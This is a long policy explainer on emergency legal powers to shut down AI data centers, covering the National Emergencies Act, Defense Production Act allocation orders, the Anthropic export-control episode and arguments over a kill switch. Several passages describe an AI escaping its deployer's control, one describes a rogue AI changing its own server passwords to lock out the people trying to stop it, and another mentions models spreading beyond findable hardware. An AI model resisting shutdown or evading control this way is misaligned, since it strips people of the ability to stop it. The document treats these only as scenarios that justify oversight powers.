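# Emergency legal powers to shut down AI data centers in the United States, Europe and the Gulf

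## What a shutdown order must do, and how emergency powers work

An AI data center is a building or campus that holds thousands of specialised processors and the power, cooling and network equipment that keep them running. Developers use these sites for training, which produces an AI model, and for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests or carry out tasks. Emergency powers are legal authorities that let a government move faster or intrude further than ordinary law allows, usually once an official has found that a crisis exists. Legislators wrote most of them before modern AI, with wars, fuel shortages or hostile foreign states in mind. Whether an official could use one to make a private company switch off a data center depends on its wording.

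On September 18, 2026, after a string of hacking incidents involving AI agents, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, set up an expert panel and directed it to consider a shutdown mechanism for advanced AI (The Indian Express, *What is a kill switch*, 2026). A federal bill with a similar aim had already stalled. A month later, the legal scholar Kevin Frazier wrote in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026) that it was still unclear who would decide on a shutdown, what exactly would be shut down, and what would justify it.

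### Who receives the order

Legal orders bind people and companies, and a data center involves several companies. The owner holds the land and the building. A separate operator may run the site day to day, looking after power, cooling and physical security. A tenant leases one or more halls and fills them with its own computers, or runs its models on computers there. The tenant's role can also be split, with a cloud company owning the machines and an AI developer renting time on them. An electricity supplier and at least one network provider serve the site from outside.

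Sometimes a single company fills most of these roles. Google and Meta build their own data centers, so Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, an article for business readers, seems to overstate how many current AI systems run in third-party data centers when it puts the share at nearly all. Still, it is common for different companies to fill these roles, and that arrangement is harder for a government to deal with.

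Each firm can do different things. The operator can cut power to a hall but normally has no passwords for the machines in it. The developer can shut its model down cleanly at every site at once, if it is willing. A landlord told to disable a model cannot do so. The electricity supplier can stop deliveries, but *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) reports that on-site backup power kept data centers running through two recent losses of grid connection. The network provider can disconnect the site, but the computers inside will keep working, and a training run that needs no outside data could continue.

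An operator that switches off a paying tenant has probably breached its lease, so it will want an order that names it before cutting power. An order that binds only the tenant does not protect the operator from liability for that breach.

### Four different demands

Refineries and chemical plants have long had emergency shutdown systems, which use instruments to halt a process when conditions turn hazardous. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes possible equivalents for AI at each layer of the technology. A government drafting a shutdown order can choose among four demands.

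A shutdown order can require someone to **stop the computers**. This is the crudest demand and the easiest to check, since a hall without power is visibly dark. Stopping them also shuts down anything else that runs on the same machines or circuits, which in a shared building might include a bank's or hospital's systems.

An order can tell the developer to **stop one model**, which spares everybody else. This is hard to verify, because an inspector looking at a rack of busy processors cannot see which model is running on them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates controls on a whole data center "high" in readiness, meaning that no technological hurdle remains. It rates monitoring by software "low", the grade for things that lack even working prototypes, and adds that software may be easier to subvert. These grades are the paper's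 own preliminary estimates, but the gap between them is wide. The paper also separates restrictions on training, inference and post-training (the further adjustment of a model already trained). The distinction matters when drafting an order, because a ban on training would not stop a dangerous model that already exists.

It can require the company to **cut off users**. Mondaq describes this, along with closing the data center entirely, as the simplest kind of switch. But the model may still be working for the company's own staff or directing its own software agents. A cutoff can also affect more people than the order covers. When the US government told Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, the company could not tell them apart from Americans and disabled access for everyone.

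Last, it can demand that the company **hand over control**. The state might requisition the site, which means taking or using private property by compulsion, usually with compensation. Or it might impose a trusteeship, in which a state appointee temporarily makes the company's decisions while its owners keep their shares. Either way, the government needs people who know how to operate what it has taken over. It can then run the model as well as stop it, which is a reason for some people to fear this demand more than the other three.

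All four assume that the model is in data centers that can be found. Barnett and colleagues call shutdown relatively straightforward in that case, but much harder, and perhaps technically impossible, once a system has spread across personal computers.

### What an emergency power consists of

Almost all emergency powers have the same parts. Each has a trigger, the fact or finding that allows a particular decision-maker to use the power. The decision-maker can issue only the orders the law permits, and there is a penalty for disobeying them. Someone, usually a court or legislature, can review the decision. The power expires on a set date or when a certain event occurs.

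Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* describes a British amendment that contains most elements of a shutdown power. The amendment, backed by 11 members of Parliament but not by the government, would let the Secretary of State order the shutdown of a whole data center or a single AI system in response to a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. The operator could challenge the order in the High Court.

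Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, writes in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025) that many constitutions let a head of state gain vast powers by declaring an emergency, while the American President's emergency powers come mainly from Congress. An American official who wants to close a data center therefore needs a statute, and would usually start with the National Emergencies Act.

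### The National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the Act in 1976, partly to clear away old emergencies. It ended the powers that rested on declarations then in force, after a two-year grace period, and set a procedure for new declarations. Under the U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* (2018) chapter, the President declares a national emergency, sends the proclamation to Congress immediately and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The main requirement is that no official may use any emergency power until the President has specified, in the declaration or a later executive order, the provisions of law under which he or other officers will act.

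George W. Bush's proclamation of September 14, 2001, three days after the terrorist attacks, is less than a page long. It declares the emergency and lists the sections of the military and Coast Guard statutes he meant to use. The White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, dated August 26, 2026, cites the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main sanctions statute, among its authorities.

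The National Emergencies Act gives access to powers that Congress put in other statutes, and contains no power of its own to close, seize or switch off anything. The Brennan Center has counted 137 powers that may become available when the President declares an emergency, and another 13 that become available when Congress does. Most of those statutes set their own conditions, which a declaration does not automatically satisfy. For example, the President may use the sanctions statute, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, only against an "unusual and extraordinary threat" whose source lies wholly or substantially outside the United States, and a new threat needs a new declaration.

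Some emergency powers need no presidential declaration because Congress lets an agency decide whether an emergency exists. In *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court* (2026), Erika Kranz, a lawyer at Harvard's environmental and energy law program, gives the example of the Energy Secretary's power over electricity supply. She writes that the Secretary can use this power without the President, and that a presidential declaration alone does not make it available.

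A third class of statutes, between those two groups, grants powers "during a national emergency" without specifying who declares one. The Justice Department's legal advisers had given conflicting answers on these statutes. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Applicability of the National Emergencies Act* (2016) settled the matter for the executive branch by concluding that the Act covers them and that the President must declare an emergency before the powers are used. It reasoned that if the Act applied only to statutes that already required a presidential declaration, its own declaration requirement would add almost nothing. The opinion also withdrew, to the extent that it conflicted, a 1982 footnote that had placed one provision of the Defense Production Act outside these rules. An official who relied on that footnote to skip the declaration would give a company resisting the order an easy argument.

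The Act does not define an emergency, require findings, or provide for judicial review. When an environmental group challenged Donald Trump's 2019 emergency declaration on the southern border, a federal district court in Washington declined to decide whether an emergency existed, reasoning that Congress had given judges no standard to apply.

Courts have been much more willing to review what presidents and agencies do after declaring an emergency than the declaration itself. Kranz sets out two cases from the COVID-19 pandemic. In 2022 the Supreme Court blocked a vaccination and masking rule for employers because, in the majority's view, a statute about workplace safety did not cover a general public health risk. In 2023 it rejected Joe Biden's cancellation of student debt, holding that a power to "waive or modify" loan rules did not extend to rewriting them. The Court did not question the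 emergency in either case, but it looked for clear words from Congress before allowing a measure of great economic weight. A company fighting a stop order would do better to argue that the statute does not let an official turn off a private computer than to challenge the declaration.

An emergency lapses on its first anniversary unless the President publishes, in the preceding ninety days, a notice continuing it. Presidents routinely do so, and the 2001 emergency was still in force in 2018 after seventeen such notices. Congress can end an emergency sooner by joint resolution. The fast-track procedure gives a committee 15 days and the full chamber three more, then the same again in the other chamber. That adds up to 36 days even if the two houses agree, and either can vote to take longer. The President can also veto the resolution, as Trump did in 2019 with both resolutions against his border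 emergency. The original Act let Congress end an emergency without the President's approval, but the Supreme Court ruled against such legislative vetoes in 1983 and Congress amended the Act two years later. For a data center, the delay matters more than the veto, since a shutdown order would have succeeded or failed well before the first vote.

The Act also contains no penalty for disobedience. Penalties come from the statutes that an emergency declaration activates, and a company remains liable for any it incurred before the emergency ended.

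### Speed, reach and a test case

The speed of a shutdown depends on how long the government takes to issue a valid order and how long the company takes to comply. The first step can be very quick under the National Emergencies Act, which has no waiting period. Trump declared an energy emergency on the day he took office in January 2025. Drafting an order that fits the underlying statute may take longer, as may giving the company any required warning, such as the one in the British proposal. A willing company may then need only the time an orderly shutdown takes. If the company refuses, Colgan and colleagues conclude, the realistic route to a shutdown in the United States is through the courts.

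A power's reach is defined by which persons an order can bind, what conduct it can require of them, and in which territory. A power can be broad in one respect and narrow in another. For example, an order might bind a developer's conduct worldwide but not bind a nearby landlord at all.

Six facts about a law are enough to compare it with any other:

1. who signs the order;
2. what that person must find or declare first;
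3. the shortest documented time to an order;
4. what the order can require, and of whom;
5. how long it lasts;
6. who can review it.

Suppose a private American developer leases halls in Texas, Frankfurt and Abu Dhabi and runs copies of the same model in all three. Different firms own and operate the buildings, and other tenants share them. Officials conclude that the model is causing serious harm, or soon will, and tell the developer to stop it, but the developer refuses. The model has not spread to computers elsewhere, so officials know where to find every copy. Stopping the Texas copy would leave the other two running. Each site is also under different law: federal and state law in Texas, German and European Union law in Frankfurt, and United Arab Emirates and emirate law in Abu Dhabi.

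Texas, Frankfurt and Abu Dhabi are realistic locations. Texas is one of the main states for new sites, Frankfurt is among the largest clusters in Europe, and Abu Dhabi has set out to attract American AI companies. The United States had about 3,000 data centers of all kinds operating in April 2026 and another 1,500 being permitted or built, according to Pew Research Center figures in 444.hu's *Trump megtiltja az amerikai cégeknek, hogy külföldön építsenek adatközpontokat* (2026). How much American computing is located abroad is now a political issue. On November 20, 2026, Trump said that he would not allow US companies to build data centers in other countries and threatened those that did with enormous taxes. ČT24's *Trump chce udržet datová centra v USA, firmám hrozí obřími daněmi* pointed out that the Constitution gives the power to tax to Congress. Even a lawful ban on new construction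 would not affect the data centers already running in Frankfurt and Abu Dhabi.

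## Three views on whether existing law is enough

Lawyers and policy analysts disagree about whether officials could stop a developer like the one in the test case. Some think the federal government already has the power to order a shutdown and lacks only rules for using it. Others think it has no power to do so that is both fast and lawful. A third group expects a new power designed for shutdowns to do more damage than the gap it would fill. Most of this debate is American and dates from the summer of 2026, when all sides argued over the government's order to Anthropic.

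### A switch without rules

The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, and by midnight the company had switched off both models for all customers worldwide. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein (2026) called the practical effect a "global kill switch". The government needed no new statute or court order. It did not publish its legal basis, but Rozenshtein thinks it most likely sent an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes an export licence requirement on one company and so avoids the public notice and comment usually required for a regulation. The department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

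Informal pressure can work too. Later that month OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, under protest. Oren Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that the request was backed only by voluntary agreements. This evidence suggests that the government can get a frontier model withdrawn or delayed very quickly, at least when the company complies.

Rozenshtein's support for the legal basis is lukewarm. He calls the framework "facially plausible" and spends much of his essay on how far it stretches. Export law covers "technology" as well as physical goods, and its deemed-export rule treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. He considers three things that the government might be controlling:

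- The model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, fit the law best. But customers of a hosted model only send in requests and receive answers, and the weights never leave the developer's servers. A control on weights would touch only the company's foreign employees, including some it might need to fix the fault that worried the government.
- Dangerous answers might count, because the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use other controlled items, such as tools for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking those answers. It would justify blocking all foreign access only if the company's filters did not work, and Anthropic and the government disagreed about that.
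- Any use of the running model is the broadest possibility and the shakiest. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners using American software over the internet. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the existing law fell short.

Even the broadest possibility applies only to foreigners. A developer that checked its customers' citizenship, which Anthropic did not do, could comply fully with an identical letter and keep its model running in Texas for American customers. To that extent, the global shutdown resulted from how Anthropic managed its customer accounts.

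Rozenshtein concludes that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to supply standards and a defined process. Michelle Lopes Maldonado outlines a possible process in *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The government would give the company written notice, a fixed time to respond and repair the fault, and an appeal. It would escalate only if the repair failed, and would try restricting one behaviour or one group of users before ordering a full shutdown. Before restricting an American model, it would have to show that the dangerous capability was not already available in foreign models or models that anyone can download.

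Maldonado's argument concerns practical harm as well as fairness. Customers who saw the models go offline will now pay for backups or hesitate to rely on American AI at all. Companies may also disclose fewer weaknesses if they expect disclosure to lead to a shutdown.

### No fast and lawful stop

Colgan and his co-authors at Brown University come close to the opposite conclusion, though about electricity. They write that if officials decided tomorrow that an AI system had escaped its deployer's control, neither federal nor state authorities could swiftly cut its power "within the law". The qualification matters because they accept that officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles in a civilizational emergency. They are concerned with a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials can identify. In that situation, officials want to shut the system off but cannot assume that a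 court will forgive them for breaking the law. The test case is of that kind, and although its developer is unwilling rather than unable to stop the system, officials still have to compel somebody.

Perez, who teaches law at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, makes the broader claim that American law regulates the risks of AI agents "without any allocation of the power to halt". Congress has created no such power, and state AI statutes impose duties such as reporting and disclosure. The President's early June 2026 executive order on advanced AI expressly declines to authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Perez does not treat the Anthropic order as a counterexample, because the government relied on a power meant for controlling exports.

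Perez breaks any power to stop a machine into four questions: what a stop can physically interrupt, who may order it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in judging that evidence. In June only the first had a settled answer, since Anthropic could cut off access. The company and the government disputed the other three. Perez accepts that courts and agencies can stop a system once its harm is visible to everyone, but he doubts that they can do so when a catastrophe unfolds faster than they can assemble a record.

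Mark and Scher (2025) present the constitutional version of this view in *Governing AI R&D*. They start from the rule that an agency has only the authority Congress gives it, and they rely on two Supreme Court decisions. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Environmental Protection Agency had read its power to set the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants as letting it push electricity generation from coal towards cleaner sources. Because the change could restructure the energy market, the Court required clear authorization from Congress, as it did in the pandemic cases, and found none. Lawyers call this requirement the major questions doctrine. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute.

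Under the two cases, an agency that wants to restrict frontier AI must find statutory language that clearly allows it to do so, and a judge will decide independently what that language means. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, so a company could easily argue that the question is a major one. Mark and Scher find no clear grant of authority. The National Institute of Standards and Technology writes AI standards but cannot enforce them. Aviation and drug regulators can police AI inside an aircraft or a medical device, but not general-purpose models.

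Mark and Scher wrote nine months before the Anthropic letter and were considering permanent schemes, such as licensing the release of models. An order to one company about one model is narrower, and a court might not see it as a major question, even though hundreds of millions of people may use that model. They also concede that emergency powers may let the government restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to an agency building lasting AI regulation on an old statute, but a weaker one to a single stop order.

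Barnett and Scher (2025), colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, had already argued in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that governments should build an "Off Switch" now, before there is any political will to use it. The term covers the technical, legal and institutional means of halting AI on demand. Their motive is fear of human extinction, but they argue that the same capacity would help against terrorism and other threats that worry people who do not share that fear.

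### A cure worse than the gap

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would prefer that governments not create an AI kill switch. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he responds to a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to limit or disable a model. He thinks it "very unlikely" that officials could use such a law immediately against a cyber intrusion, and far more likely that they would misuse it or create unforeseen problems.

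He is especially wary because AI is an information technology, and a government that can switch it off could use that power to restrict speech. Reason's article describes a 2010 proposal for an internet kill switch, which its supporters dropped partly because of the same concern and partly because central control would have created a single point of failure.

Thierer accepts that companies may sometimes need to shut down their own systems, but he argues that once the government sets a standard, companies aim to meet it instead of competing to exceed it, which creates "a sort of false baseline of safety". He also argues that American developers would bear costs that Chinese developers avoid. He cites commercial drones, where the United States required years of approvals and China, which did not, came to dominate the market. The comparison fits a licensing scheme better than an emergency power,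 since a stop order affects a company only in a crisis, though part of the burden would be constant because the bill would also require developers to keep the means of shutdown ready at all times.

The Washington Examiner op-ed *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) begins with a scenario in which a rogue AI has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. An order to the developer would then achieve nothing unless someone else could still reach the machines.

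A commentary from the R Street Institute on the Anthropic order offers better evidence for the misuse argument. The method of bypassing Anthropic's safeguards that prompted the order also worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the government put no similar controls on OpenAI. Four months earlier, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The commentary concludes that any administration can now use the same tool against any AI company that becomes inconvenient, without having to show harm.

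This record is suspicious, but it does not prove a grudge. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Anthropic answered that the weakness was narrow and that the government already knew of it.

### Where the views fit together

Rozenshtein and the Brown researchers can both be right because he describes a letter about access to a model, sent to a company that obeyed it, while they describe a power cut in a situation where no private firm acts voluntarily. The June action was fast largely because Anthropic complied, and the episode does not show how long the government would have needed to overcome a refusal.

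The Brown researchers and Thierer also partly agree. Colgan and colleagues complain that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry it out. Thierer doubts that giving an official the power to order a shutdown would produce one in time.

The bill's sponsor, Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, shares the R Street Institute's complaint about the June order. In *AI is already too powerful* (2026), he says that Washington "had to improvise with a blunt trade instrument", with no defined thresholds and no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He points out that regulators already order recalls of contaminated food and dangerous cars. His bill would have officials restrict a model first and shut it down only if nothing less would work.

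Lieu and Thierer disagree largely about whether writing the power into law would limit it or enlarge it, which depends on whether the power already exists. If the export letter was lawful, the government can already stop some models with hardly any procedure, and a statute requiring notice and allowing appeals could limit that power, provided Congress also closed the old route. If the courts would strike the letter down, a statute would give officials a new power, and Thierer's warning becomes much more serious.

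### Five points in dispute

1. **Do supply statutes permit stop orders?** The Defense Production Act lets the President direct how companies allocate materials, services and facilities. Mark and Scher say that Congress wrote it to secure supplies and that using it to restrict AI would carry a high risk of losing in court. They admit that a generous reading might let a President tell cloud companies to refuse customers the government has not vetted. If the refused customer is the developer, that is close to a stop order.

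2. **Do foreign-threat statutes reach domestic machines?** Sanctions and export laws need some foreign element. An American company running a model in Texas for American customers supplies very little of one.

3. **Can officials issue an order and have it obeyed within hours?** They managed it in June. A regulation is far slower. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment and up to 90 days of further review, which comes to seven or eight months if every stage runs its full length. Agencies can skip the comment period for "good cause", an exception that judges read narrowly. A letter to one company avoids all these stages, but officials may still have to enforce it against a company that ignores it.

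4. **Would courts uphold an order?** Besides clear authority, judges expect an agency to give reasons that match its evidence, and in June the government disclosed no specific national-security finding. Free speech is a further hazard. Mark and Scher expect a court to give models or their output some First Amendment protection, though the Supreme Court has not ruled on the matter. On their analysis the government could require approval for a model under clear standards with prompt decisions and access to a judge. For an outright ban it might have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable harm. Negotiation ended the Anthropic dispute after nineteen days, so the government never had to defend the order to a final judgment.

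5. **Do orders bind sites abroad?** Maldonado thinks a shutdown power works fully only on models that an American vendor hosts and whose weights it has not released. Within that limit it can reach a long way, since one letter to Anthropic ended access worldwide. An obedient developer could switch off its copies in Frankfurt and Abu Dhabi from the United States. If it refused, American officials would need the cooperation of the firms that run those buildings, or of the German and Emirati governments.

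## Whether the Defense Production Act can order a company to stop

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in September 1950, less than three months after the Korean War began, so that the President could direct metals and factory time to the military. The Act gives him unusually direct control over how private companies use their factories and equipment. Whether he can use it to close a data center depends mostly on the meaning of "allocate". The President may allocate services and facilities, and a data center is a facility that provides a service. Mark and Scher expect a court to read "allocate" as a power to secure supplies, which would rule out using it against a dangerous model. The government's best response would be to cite a 1942 order that closed the country's gold mines.

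### In force until December 11

Most of the Act's powers, including the power to allocate, expire unless Congress renews them. In August 2026 they were due to expire on September 30, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Section 2004 of a stopgap funding law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved the date to December 11, 2026. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and it became law the day after the House vote. In October Trump used the Act again, to fund petroleum production and refining, as Akin's *Presidential Determination Pursuant To Section 303 Of The Defense Production Act* (2026) records.

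The Act is therefore in force, but only for a short time. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) reports that the White House has asked Congress for another stopgap, this one running to March 31. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described a further extension as apparently inevitable at the end of November, though party leaders had not agreed on one. Funding the government does not automatically renew the Act. Congress has to change the Act's own expiry date, as it did in September with a single sentence in a long bill.

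The Act's powers could lapse again, as they did for about six weeks in 2025. Congress renewed them for five years in 2014 and six years in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, but it missed the 2025 deadline and revived them only in November. A company that received a stop order shortly before a lapse would have good reason to delay complying.

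### Priority orders and allocation orders

Title I contains the Act's compulsory powers. One sentence of the U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders* gives the President the two main ones.

The first power lets the President require a company to perform contracts that he "deems necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" before its other work, and make any capable company accept such a contract. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, calls this power the Act's workhorse. Defense officials use it regularly, including for software.

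A priority order could push a model off its machines without mentioning the model. The government would order all the capacity of a data hall for its own work, and the supplier would have to serve that order first. This works best against a cloud company, which rents out computing as its ordinary business. It works less well in the test case, because the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for "a service not performed", unless the department directs otherwise. A developer that sells only answers from its model could say that it does not rent out machines, and the building's operator could say that the machines belong to the developer. The government would also need a genuine use for the capacity and would have to pay for it.

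The second power lets the President allocate facilities, services and materials "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he judges necessary for the national defense. He can do this without a contract or a government purchase. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court, describes the wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching". Rozenshtein cites Baker's finding that presidents have barely used the power since the Korean War.

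Both powers require a "national defense" purpose, a term the Act defines broadly. It covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure, meaning systems whose loss would seriously weaken the country. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, complains of an "ever-expanding definition". Officials could readily rely on the infrastructure clause to stop a model that is breaking into power companies or hospitals. They would have more trouble using the Act against a model that is defrauding its users, or one that has alarmed its testers but not yet done any harm.

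Title I also requires the President to make two findings, though when they are required is open to argument. According to the Congressional Research Service, any use of Title I requires the President to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without dislocating the civilian market enough to cause appreciable hardship. The text of the subsection is narrower, requiring the findings when the President wants to control the *general distribution* of a *material* in the civilian market. An order that allocated all advanced AI chips in the country would plainly need them. An order to one developer about three data halls probably would not, although a careful official would make the findings anyway, since a court might follow the broader reading. Advanced chips are scarce enough for the first finding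 to be credible.

### Whether allocating includes forbidding

Any allocation of a limited supply denies it to somebody. During the Korean War the government used the allocation power to divide aluminum and copper between military and civilian production, and a manufacturer that received no copper had to stop making whatever needed it, even without an order to close. On this view, an order to stop a data center is an allocation that gives one recipient nothing.

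The War Production Board, which ran the wartime economy, went further on October 8, 1942, when it issued Limitation Order L-208, telling operators of nonessential gold mines to close them in the shortest possible time. They had seven days to stop breaking new ore and sixty days to end all work except the upkeep needed to keep the mines safe. The Board was using a statute that let the President allocate materials and facilities "in such manner, upon such conditions and to such extent" as he thought necessary. Congress reused that phrase almost word for word in the 1950 Act, having seen what officials did with it eight years before. This is the strongest evidence that allocating can include closing a lawful business.

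The mine owners sued for compensation and lost. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Supreme Court held that the order had not taken their property in the constitutional sense, because the government never occupied the mines and had no use for the gold. The majority stressed that wartime regulation often costs owners income without entitling them to payment. Justice Harlan dissented because the order had closed the mines outright.

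Under the ruling, a developer ordered to stop would probably struggle to recover its lost revenue from the government during a war, but would have a better chance outside wartime. The ruling is less helpful on the meaning of "allocate", because the Court was deciding a question of compensation.

The analogy to the wartime gold mine closures has a weak point. The War Production Board closed the mines because it wanted their miners and machinery for copper and other war work, where they were in short supply. Officials who stop a dangerous model may only want the developer to stop. If nobody else needs the chips, it is hard to say that the government has allocated them.

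An earlier case, *L. P. Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), supports the same conclusion. The government had barred a Washington fuel dealer from receiving new supplies for a year after it broke the rationing rules. The Supreme Court upheld the order, reasoning that a wasteful dealer is a poor channel for scarce fuel, but said officials could not use the allocation power simply to punish. By the same logic, an order that appeared to punish an AI developer for recklessness would be vulnerable in court, while one that explained who else needed the computing power might survive.

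Current regulations support both sides. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System*, which sets out the Commerce Department's procedures for Title I, provides for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for later government orders, and an allotment caps how much of something it may use for a given purpose. A directive makes it take, or refrain from taking, a specified action, such as stopping production of an item or no longer using selected services or facilities. The department has therefore already interpreted the Act as allowing it to prohibit activity. But the same rules reserve allocation for cases where supply is too short for priority orders to meet defense needs, or where relying on priority orders would cause severe and prolonged disruption to the ordinary economy. A directive issued without a shortage would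 violate the department's own policy. Commerce could write a new rule, but that would take time and the rule would look designed to justify the shutdown.

Judges may still hesitate over the scale of a shutdown order. Rozenshtein thinks the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority for measures of great economic weight, hurts the government more the further an order strays from ordinary purchasing. He also notes that the Defense Production Act explicitly grants power to direct economic activity, unlike the laws in most of the cases where the doctrine has defeated a president. The allocation clause is deliberately broad, but a court would more easily apply it to one company's machines than to a nationwide halt to AI training.

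A court would probably uphold an order that moves computing to an identified defense need, even if that stops the model. It would probably strike down an order that only stops the model, unless the facts alarmed the judge enough to rely on the gold-mine precedent.

### What Congress took out, and how the Act bites

Title II of the 1950 Act let the President requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The lapse matters a great deal if officials want to take over a data center and run it, but less if they want to stop it. The original Act granted requisition and allocation as separate powers, so allocation never meant taking possession, and the loss of the requisition power does not obviously narrow the allocation power. Still, a developer's lawyers would argue that a total and indefinite ban on using a building amounts to requisition, which the Act no longer authorizes.

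One seizure power survives in a different law, section 3816 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which comes from the military draft statute of 1948. It lets the President place a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy program. If the company refuses to fill the order, the President may take immediate possession of its plant and operate it, with fair compensation. The power applies only when a company refuses to produce something, so a developer that refuses to stop producing would not trigger it. Officials could place a military order that they expected the developer to reject and then seize the site, but access to a hosted model is not clearly an "article", and a judge would recognise the order as a pretext. Harry Truman's seizure of the steel mills failed in 1952 partly because he had not used routes like this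 one that Congress had provided.

The penalties for disobeying Title I are modest. Section 4513 of Title 50 provides for a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both, for a willful violation. A company spending billions on computing would hardly notice the fine, though its executives would notice the prison term. Two other provisions matter more for a shutdown:

- The government can ask a federal court for an injunction as soon as it thinks a company is about to disobey. Defying an injunction is contempt of court, and a judge can raise the cost each day until the company gives in.
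- Nobody is liable for damages for something done to comply with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid.

The second provision protects an operator that fears being sued for breach of its lease. If an allocation order named the operator, it could comply and leave the developer to argue with the government. This may be the Act's most useful provision in the test case, because the developer has refused and the operator in Texas has no reason to refuse.

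### Use on running businesses

Recent presidents have mostly used the Act to increase supply. In 2020 Trump invoked it to keep meat-processing plants open. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that in June 2026, with the war against Iran depleting missile stocks, he used the Act's provisions for voluntary agreements among companies. The October petroleum measure offered money.

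In 2026 the Energy Department used the Act to order Sable Offshore, a Houston oil company, to restart a pipeline system on the California coast that had been idle since a spill in 2015. The order was compulsory in form, but Sable wanted to restart and state authorities wanted the system to stay shut, so the order protected Sable from California more than it pressured the company. It is good evidence that the executive branch will use the Act on one named facility against strong local opposition. Because Sable was willing and the order required a restart, it offers little evidence of how the Act would work on an unwilling company or in a shutdown.

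Anthropic was the only AI company threatened under Title I. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to accept the Pentagon's terms by that Friday or be compelled under the Act. The company's contract barred the use of its Claude models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but Hegseth wanted a clause allowing any lawful use.

Rozenshtein, in an analysis republished by the Institute for Law and AI, distinguishes two demands that the threat might have covered. The government could have asked for the same model without the contractual limits. He thinks the broad allocation clause arguably favors the government on that demand, since it could claim to be changing only the conditions of supply. Or it could have asked Anthropic to retrain the model without its safety restrictions. That looks like an order for a new product, which the Act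 does not clearly let officials demand. It would also raise a free speech problem if training choices count as the company's expression.

A stop order avoids the new-product objection entirely, since it asks the developer to make nothing. The difficulty moves to the question of shortage.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer whom Rozenshtein cites, expected a company in Anthropic's position to comply under protest and immediately ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. With a stop order, that sequence would suit the government, because the model would be off while the lawyers argued. A developer determined to keep running would have to disobey before a court ruled and accept the criminal risk. A threat can also work without a lawsuit. Baker observes that merely having a possible power can be "sufficient leverage" to get a result through consultation, though it was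 not sufficient in this case. Anthropic held out, and Trump told federal agencies to stop using its models, which is close to the opposite of compelling the company to supply them.

An earlier and milder precedent is Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since rescinded, which used Title VII of the Act to make developers report on their training runs, safety tests and the security of their model weights. That power only lets the government collect information, but officials need information before they can order a shutdown, because an order that names the wrong data hall could shut down unrelated services, such as a hospital's computer systems.

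### A compute allocation order in outline

An official who wanted to use the Act against the Texas copy, and to survive the first hearing, would allocate the machines and say little about the model's character. The order might run as follows:

1. **Purpose.** The Secretary of Homeland Security has determined in writing that protecting named electricity and hospital networks from a continuing intrusion, and restoring those already damaged, is a national defense program.
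2. **Shortage.** The defenders need a stated amount of advanced computing immediately, and priority orders cannot supply it in time.
3. **Set-aside.** The developer must reserve the processors in the listed halls for government orders under that program.
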